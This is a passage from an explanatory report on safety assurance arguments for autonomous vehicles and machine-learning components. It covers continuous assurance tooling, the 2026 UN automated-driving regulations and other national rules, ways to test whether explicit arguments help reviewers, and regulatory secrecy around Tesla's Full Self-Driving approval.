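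Another example is an emergency braking system much like the car in this report. Its camera network was trained on 8,160 simulated pictures, with rain between 0 and 20 on a scale that goes up to 100. A second network was trained on the same range of conditions to detect unfamiliar pictures. If developers retrained only the camera network, with rain up to 60, the second network would probably still raise alarms in rain that the camera network could now handle. The developers would have to retrain the second network too and repeat its tests.

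The toolchain can automate much of this. *Workflow Automation for Cyber Physical System Development Processes* (Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues) describes workflows that repeatedly collect data, train a network and evaluate it. If a step fails, the program can skip the steps that have already succeeded. But the paper lists verification and assurance among the activities the team still had to integrate. A workflow could therefore produce a new network automatically, but engineers had to update the assurance argument themselves.

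One Vanderbilt example, a small racing car, avoids most of this work because its argument doesn't depend on what the network has learned. The car has a Simplex architecture, in which a monitor uses equations describing the car to check whether a steering command could lead to a collision and, if so, switches to a slower backup controller. Karsai and colleagues ran the monitor 20 times with each of two learned controllers, and it added about 7 to 20 milliseconds on average. Developers can retrain either controller without losing the monitor's guarantee, as long as the equations still describe the car and the obstacle positions are correct.

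The builders argue that keeping these records by hand is time-consuming and error-prone. However, Karsai and colleagues highlight results on the monitors' speed and low number of false alarms, not on the time developers save when a network changes. Traub's *Transitioning Assurance Case Technology to Production* reports on ArcCert, a Lockheed Martin tool that builds assurance cases continuously as teams develop aviation software. In preliminary results, users reported needing less time and effort to prepare for certification.

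### Rebuilding the argument automatically

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a framework in which software rebuilds parts of the argument after a change. Engineers add annotations to the goals in a GSN diagram:

| Annotation | What it tells the software |
|---|---|
| `deferred=true` | The evidence for this goal will come later. |
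| `monitor_id`, `monitor_expr` | Which monitor belongs to the goal, and what condition it checks. |
| `confidence_threshold="0.95"` | The goal reopens if confidence falls below 95%. |
| `evidence_cost` | How much time or effort new evidence would take. |

The framework has three phases, including design and operation. During design, engineers verify models of the system and create the first version of the argument. During operation, monitors check the assumptions, and a violation reopens the corresponding goal and attaches a log to it.

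The third phase begins when engineers change the system or an alarm persists. They collect the changes, logs, incident reports and reopened goals. An impact analysis then classifies each goal as valid, invalid or uncertain. Engineers rank the invalid and uncertain goals by cost and importance for safety, and choose a proof, a simulation or a manual review for each. Once they have new evidence for a goal, they close it and increase its version number.

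Retraining the camera's network would leave the goal about the brakes valid but make the goal about the camera's error invalid. The goal about delay might be uncertain until someone measures the new network's speed.

Abeywickrama and colleagues implemented only the design phase. They demonstrated it on a model of a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear storage facility. The robot slows down when radiation passes a first threshold and stops at a second, higher one. They used two verification tools:

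- RoboChart, with the model checker FDR4, examines the control logic. It confirmed, for example, that the safety controller never gets stuck, in a model with 209 states.
- PRISM calculates probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone.

When an engineer saves the file that lists the properties, a program called PRISM2GSN runs PRISM and turns the results into an argument, written as a new GSN diagram for AdvoCATE. The diagram has one goal for the whole set of properties and a smaller goal for each property, with its formula as context and its PRISM result as evidence.

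Engineers link the RoboChart results by hand and insert the annotations by hand after PRISM2GSN has generated the diagram. The monitors, confidence scores and automatic impact analysis are still future work, as is using the framework for systems with learned components.

The trigger can also miss a change to the model, because the program, as described, reacts only when someone saves the properties file. The published model gives the robot a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone on each move, so over four moves the risk is at most $1 - 0.99^4 \approx 3.9\%$. If a software update raised the chance to 2% per move, the maximum risk would be about 7.8%. An engineer would enter the new value in the model file, but the argument would still contain the old result until someone saved the properties file.

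### A link doesn't show that the evidence is good enough

Even an up-to-date link shows only that a claim depends on a result. The result may be about something else or count against the claim.

The nuclear robot has an example of a result about something else. One property is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into Caution mode. The printed formula is:

$$P_{\ge 1}\,[F\,(\text{rad} = 1 \land \text{sw} = 1)]$$

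$F$ means "at some point", $\text{rad} = 1$ means warning-level radiation, and $\text{sw} = 1$ means Caution mode. The formula therefore requires every mission to encounter warning-level radiation at some point while the robot is in Caution mode. In the published model, about $0.99^4 \times 0.9^4 \approx 63\%$ of missions succeed with only safe readings. These missions make the formula false, although the robot does nothing wrong in them. Each time PRISM2GSN rebuilt the argument, it would correctly link the goal to this wrong formula.

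In the parking system, a test result could count against the claim it is used to support. The system's scenario-testing tool, OpenSBT, searches for scenarios in which the system fails and returns them. The published rules use this output to support the goal about the complete system, but no rule requires the list of failures to be empty. If the other goals held, the bus could therefore derive the claim that the car is safe even when OpenSBT had found scenarios in which it isn't. Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't establish the validity of individual claims, such as whether further failing tests exist.

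A faulty wrapper can make the link wrong. The wrapper for OpenSBT should read the specifications from its second input and the operational design domain from its third, but the printed code reads both from the second. This may just be a slip in the paper, but if the real code did the same, the table would contain a claim about tests in a domain that the tests never used. Rushby notes that the bus can't inspect the contents of a tool's result, and that a claim can even have "John says it's so" as its support. Someone still has to check the tool, the wrapper and the meaning of the claim.

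### Replacing a foundation model

Some newer vehicles and robots use foundation models, which are large networks that are trained on broad data and can interpret both pictures and language. A new version of a foundation model can differ from the old one in far more ways than a retrained distance estimator differs from its predecessor. In their research agenda, Zheng and colleagues set the goal of letting developers replace such a model and renew only the affected contracts and evidence, rather than certify the whole system again. They say that principled rules for doing this still have to be developed.

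An update that preserves the interface contract may need only local checks, but one that changes what the interface means can invalidate several claims about other parts of the system. Suppose the old perception model reports cyclists as "pedestrians", while the new one has a separate category for them. The new model's output has the same format and is more precise. But if the planner slows down only for pedestrians, the car may no longer slow down for cyclists, even though nobody has changed the planner.

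Zheng and colleagues therefore want contracts to define the categories, units, coordinate systems and treatment of unknown objects, and to have their own version numbers. The new category would then require a new version of the contract, so the developers would know to check the planner again.

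## What do regulators ask for, and do explicit arguments improve their judgement?

An approval authority has to judge an argument that the manufacturer wrote about its own car. The authority did not train the network, write the contracts or choose the tests, so it relies on the manufacturer to show how the results support the claims. In 2026, regulators agreed on the first worldwide rules for what manufacturers of self-driving cars have to show.

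### The United Nations rules of June 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body for vehicle rules, approved two texts on automated driving on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. There are two texts because countries belong to two different treaties:

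- UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) falls under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals.
- Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 agreement, which also includes countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. Each country decides whether and how to turn it into national law.

R185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the regulation on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

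Both texts require a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's reading of the draft GTR, calls it the draft's "center of gravity". The manufacturer has to present claims, arguments and evidence that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk. The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and road tests. The manufacturer also has to run a safety management system with regular audits, describe the operational design domain, and report safety-relevant events to the authorities once the cars are on the road. The authorities may ask for demonstrations or more tests if they doubt a claim.

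The rules contain few numbers. One requirement in the draft is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" (ADS means automated driving system), but Sidley found no quantitative performance limits. According to a meeting report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said that the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

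Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that the overall benchmark in the UN rules is a competent human driver. This is stricter than Waymo's benchmark, the average of all human drivers, so a manufacturer with a record similar to Waymo's would need a further argument to show that it meets the UN benchmark.

### What counts as enough testing?

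The R185 paragraphs quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* are more specific about tests. Manufacturers have to explain how they chose their scenarios, how they measure coverage of the operational design domain, and what level of coverage they are aiming for. The scenarios have to include three kinds of situation:

- nominal situations, such as following a car in light traffic
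- critical situations, such as a sudden stop by the car ahead
- failure situations, such as the loss of a sensor

The authority then checks whether "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars" (virtual, track and real-world tests) is sufficient to support the claims in the safety case. This check explicitly covers the link between results and claims, so test reports alone would not be enough.

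Foretellix, which sells software that measures coverage, says that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation. The paragraphs it quotes require only that the tests have reasonable coverage, and real-world driving is one of the three pillars.

High coverage can also hide claims that lack valid support. Suppose the developers of the braking car divide their operational design domain into 60 combinations of five speed bands, four kinds of weather and three kinds of light. They simulate all 60 and test 20 of them on a track or road, all in dry weather or fog. Combined coverage is 100%. But if nobody has compared simulated rain with real rain on a lens, the claims about the 15 rainy combinations have no valid support. An authority can notice this only if the argument shows which results each claim relies on.

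Coverage does not give a failure rate either. Ten runs without a failure in each of the 15 rainy combinations would total 150 runs. Even if the simulator is valid and scenarios are drawn at random within each combination, these runs would support only an upper limit of about 2% on the failure rate at 95% confidence, and only for an equal mix of the 15 combinations.

### Rules that regulators are still working out

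The UN groups have continued to work on how to apply the rules. A guidance document of 13 November 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, covers the structure of safety cases and the evidence for each requirement. It is meant to help manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules consistently. In October, the European Commission included generating evidence for safety cases among the topics that need further work.

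The same month, Japan raised the harder problem of new "end-to-end" driving systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. Japan said it is hard to see how such a model makes its decisions, to reproduce its behaviour, or to find the cause of an accident. It proposed that regulators identify the main issues, discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and then amend the rules.

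End-to-end systems also change the argument. In the braking car, the reported distance connects separate claims about the camera and the controller. An end-to-end model may not compute this distance explicitly, in which case developers can't write a contract for the distance or prove claims about a separate controller. They can still analyse or test the model as a whole.

The Commission also presented research on warning signs that could show whether the claims in a safety case still hold after a car goes on sale. In a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With such indicators, a manufacturer could react to risky behaviour before there are enough crashes to count. But an indicator that scores 0.883 would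 still give many false alarms, because normal driving is far more common than crashes.

### What the European Union, China and the United States ask for

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how EU authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers have to provide documentation showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and the regulation includes criteria for judging results from virtual tests. Test results alone can't show that a risk is reasonable, so the documentation has to contain some reasoning.

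China helped to draft GTR 26 and announced a mandatory national standard in August 2026. From 1 July 2027, the standard applies to vehicles with Level 3 systems, which may ask a driver to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't depend on a driver within their operational design domain. *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (China Daily, 2026) reports that manufacturers must carry out simulation, field and road tests and improve their safety assurance throughout the product's life. The ministry's summary doesn't mention a safety case. But *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the standard builds on the GTR and adds more detailed technical requirements. The standard may therefore require an argument as well as results.

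The United States took part in the UN work, and *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, lists "a valid Safety Case" among the draft's requirements. Sidley nevertheless says the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules. American vehicle standards must be specific and objective, which suits a test with a numerical limit better than an argument about acceptable risk. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases.

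| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it ask for an argument? |
|---|---|---|
| UN R185 | Due to take effect at the end of January 2027 | Yes, with evidence from all three kinds of test |
| GTR 26 | Approved, but countries have to adopt it nationally | Yes, with evidence from all three kinds of test |
| EU 2022/1426 | In force | It asks for documentation that shows the absence of unreasonable risk |
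| China's standard | Applies from July 2027 | The ministry's summary mentions tests and safety assurance, but no safety case |
| US guidance | NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 | Possibly, on a voluntary basis |

### Aviation uses objectives

In aircraft software certification, by contrast, DO-178C gives developers a list of objectives, such as showing that the code meets its requirements, and they provide evidence for each. Developers mostly rely on the standard for the reasons why meeting these objectives together makes the software safe enough. Denney and Pai criticise tool qualification for leaving the link to safety implicit, and the same criticism applies here.

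Trained networks don't fit this scheme well, because many DO-178C objectives depend on tracing each piece of code to a requirement, and nobody can do that for a network's weights. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore set out additional objectives for data, training and the trained model, an approach it calls learning assurance. Formal methods are one way to verify the model, for example by showing that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE began developing a joint process standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for aviation products that use machine learning.

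These documents mainly specify what developers should demonstrate at each step of development. An applicant can satisfy them without giving an argument that connects a proof to a claim about the whole aircraft. The aircraft's safety assessment, which sets the requirements for each component, has to provide that connection.

### Guidance on building the argument

AMLAS, the University of York method used for SMIRK's safety case, provides GSN patterns for learned components. It derives requirements for the network from the safety requirements of the whole system.

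The verification results support a claim that the trained network meets these derived requirements. AMLAS allows both tests and formal verification as support. Developers who use tests must also show that the test data are suitable and were not used to develop the network. A proof that small changes to an image don't alter the network's output would therefore support a claim that the network meets a robustness requirement, and the part of the argument above that claim would show why the system needs the requirement.

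ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles more broadly. It supplements ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard that Salay and Czarnecki found hard to apply to learned components, and includes guidance on assurance arguments for AI. UL 4600, an American standard, covers the entire autonomous product. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes its safety case as based on claims and covering the vehicle, the infrastructure and the processes. For the braking car, AMLAS would help structure the branch of the argument about the camera network, while UL 4600 would also cover matters such as maintenance, which affects whether the radar still faces straight ahead.

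### Does writing the argument in logic help?

In *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), the NASA researcher Patrick Graydon questioned whether formalising assurance arguments helps anyone. He observed that many computer scientists associate formality with rigour. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification, but he pointed out that this doesn't make a safety argument in formal logic better than one in English, or worth the extra cost. The formal version could even be worse, because fewer people can read it. A brake engineer might notice a wrong claim about stopping distances in English but overlook the same mistake in a formula.

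Graydon objects to formal logic, not to writing the argument down. An authority can therefore agree with him and still ask for explicit claims and links, as the UN rules do.

The case for formalisation is that once a computer has confirmed that the conclusion follows from the premises, reviewers can concentrate on whether the premises are true. *Mechanized Support for Assurance Case Argumentation* and Assurance 2.0 both favour this kind of reasoning. The example of Isabelle/SACM shows that developers have to choose between an argument that more people can read and one that a computer can check more fully.

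Mistakes in published work give some idea of what each approach can catch:

| Mistake | Could a computer find it? |
|---|---|
| The text of the Tokeneer argument gives premise and conclusion the wrong way round. | Yes, if both claims were written in logic |
| SMIRK's requirement allows at most 1% of sequences with more than one miss, but the complete detector has 2.3%. | Yes, by comparing two numbers |
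| The parking system's rules accept a scenario search even if it found failures. | Only if someone had first required an empty list of failures |
| The nuclear robot's formula requires every mission to encounter high radiation. | No, because the computer doesn't know what the engineers meant |

A computer could find the SMIRK mistake without formal logic, which supports Graydon's doubts about the cost. To find the robot mistake, an expert has to compare the formula with its intended meaning, which is easier when the English claim is next to it. We can see all four mistakes because both the claim and its support were published, but we can't tell from four examples how many mistakes reviewers overlook.

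Regulators also make mistakes in cross-references. A proposal of November 2026 corrects wrong paragraph numbers in GTR 26, including a reference to paragraph 6.3.1.1 that should point to 4.3.1.1. The regulation also has a section 6.3.1, so a program that checks only whether the paragraph exists could miss the error. Someone has to read both paragraphs to notice it. A year earlier, in November 2025, Canada had submitted a paper on verifying the traceability of safety claims, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*.

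### How to test whether arguments help reviewers

Graydon regarded the benefit of formalisation as an open question and suggested experiments to settle it. The same kind of experiment could test explicit arguments in general. Researchers could plant known mistakes in a safety case and randomly assign reviewers to three groups. One group would receive only the test reports and proofs, the second would also receive an argument in English, and the third would receive the same evidence with an argument in logic. The researchers would compare how many mistakes each group found, how many sound claims it rejected and how long it took.

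Suppose half the reviewers in such a study find a particular mistake without an argument, and 70% find it with one. The study would need about 90 reviewers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. With ten per group, it would probably miss it. Giving each reviewer several mistakes to find would help, but less than one might expect, because a reviewer who finds one mistake is more likely to find the others.

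The kind of mistakes planted matters as much as the numbers. If they are all broken links or reversed inferences, the groups with an argument will look good, since these mistakes exist only in an argument. A fair test would include mistakes such as testing only cars with worn brake pads or using a simulator that nobody checked in rain. An argument might make these easier to find, or its tidy diagram might make reviewers less suspicious.

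*Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) proposes a bottom-up method for reviewing safety cases for automated driving. Assessors first judge how well the evidence supports each claim, then use those judgements to assess the credibility of the whole case. This is close to the check authorities are asked to make under R185. The method works only if the manufacturer has stated which evidence is meant to support each claim.

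### Language models as authors and reviewers

In 2024, researchers experimented with using language models to fill in GSN patterns, and they have since tried using them to review finished arguments. Accuracy figures from these reviews are easy to misread, because most links in a serious safety case are sound, so a model that accepted every link would still score highly.

Suppose a case has 200 links between claims and evidence, and ten of them are faulty. A language model finds eight of the ten but also raises false alarms about 19 of the 190 sound links. It classifies 179 links correctly, an accuracy of 89.5%. A program that approves every link without checking any would have an accuracy of 95%. The useful figures are therefore the share of faults the model finds (80%) and the share of its alarms that are real (8 out of 27, or about 30%).

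With these figures, the model could still be useful, because an engineer would have to check only 27 links instead of 200 to find eight of the ten faults. But the authority couldn't treat the other 173 links as approved, because two of them are faulty. If a similar model had also written the argument, the checking model might miss the errors that the writing model made.

A model that fills in a pattern can also produce a fluent claim for every blank, even when no evidence exists. For the braking car, it might write "the simulator is valid for rain" because the pattern has a place for a claim about validity. It is safer to let the model propose each claim but require a person, or a program such as AdvoCATE, to attach an actual result to it. If there is no result, the claim stays marked as undeveloped.

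### When the public can't see the argument

Explicit links help only the people who are allowed to read them. The Netherlands approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving in April 2026 and has since promoted it for use across the EU. Despite its name, this driver-assistance system requires a human to pay attention, so R185 would not cover it. Kirkham and Mannes (2026) report in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* that the Dutch road authority RDW won't tell the public how it evaluated the system or why it considers the system safe. RDW told Reuters that these details would reveal Tesla's commercial secrets. Emails obtained through a public-records request show that Tesla had pressed for confidentiality since late 2024.

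There are reasons to want an independent check. Reuters reported in June that Tesla had given several European regulators, including RDW, inflated safety data from the United States. RDW replied that it had not relied on Tesla's statistics and had done its own "extensive testing" on closed tracks and public roads, in various conditions.

That may well be true, but outsiders can't judge what the tests support because RDW hasn't specified how it measured performance or safety. Readers of its statement can't work out a limit on the failure rate or tell whether a test counted as passed when the driver had to intervene. Some European experts in vehicle-safety law told Kirkham and Mannes that RDW is withholding far too much.

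Manufacturers have secrets worth protecting, such as their training data and network designs, and detailed test results could show competitors where a system is weak. But much of an argument can be published without these details. For example, a reader can see the SMIRK discrepancy from two numbers without learning how the network works. An authority could publish its claims, the conditions and number of its tests, and what it counted as a failure. Dutch drivers currently can't find out whether RDW's tests included the kinds of situation in which Tesla's system has been involved in crashes in the United States.
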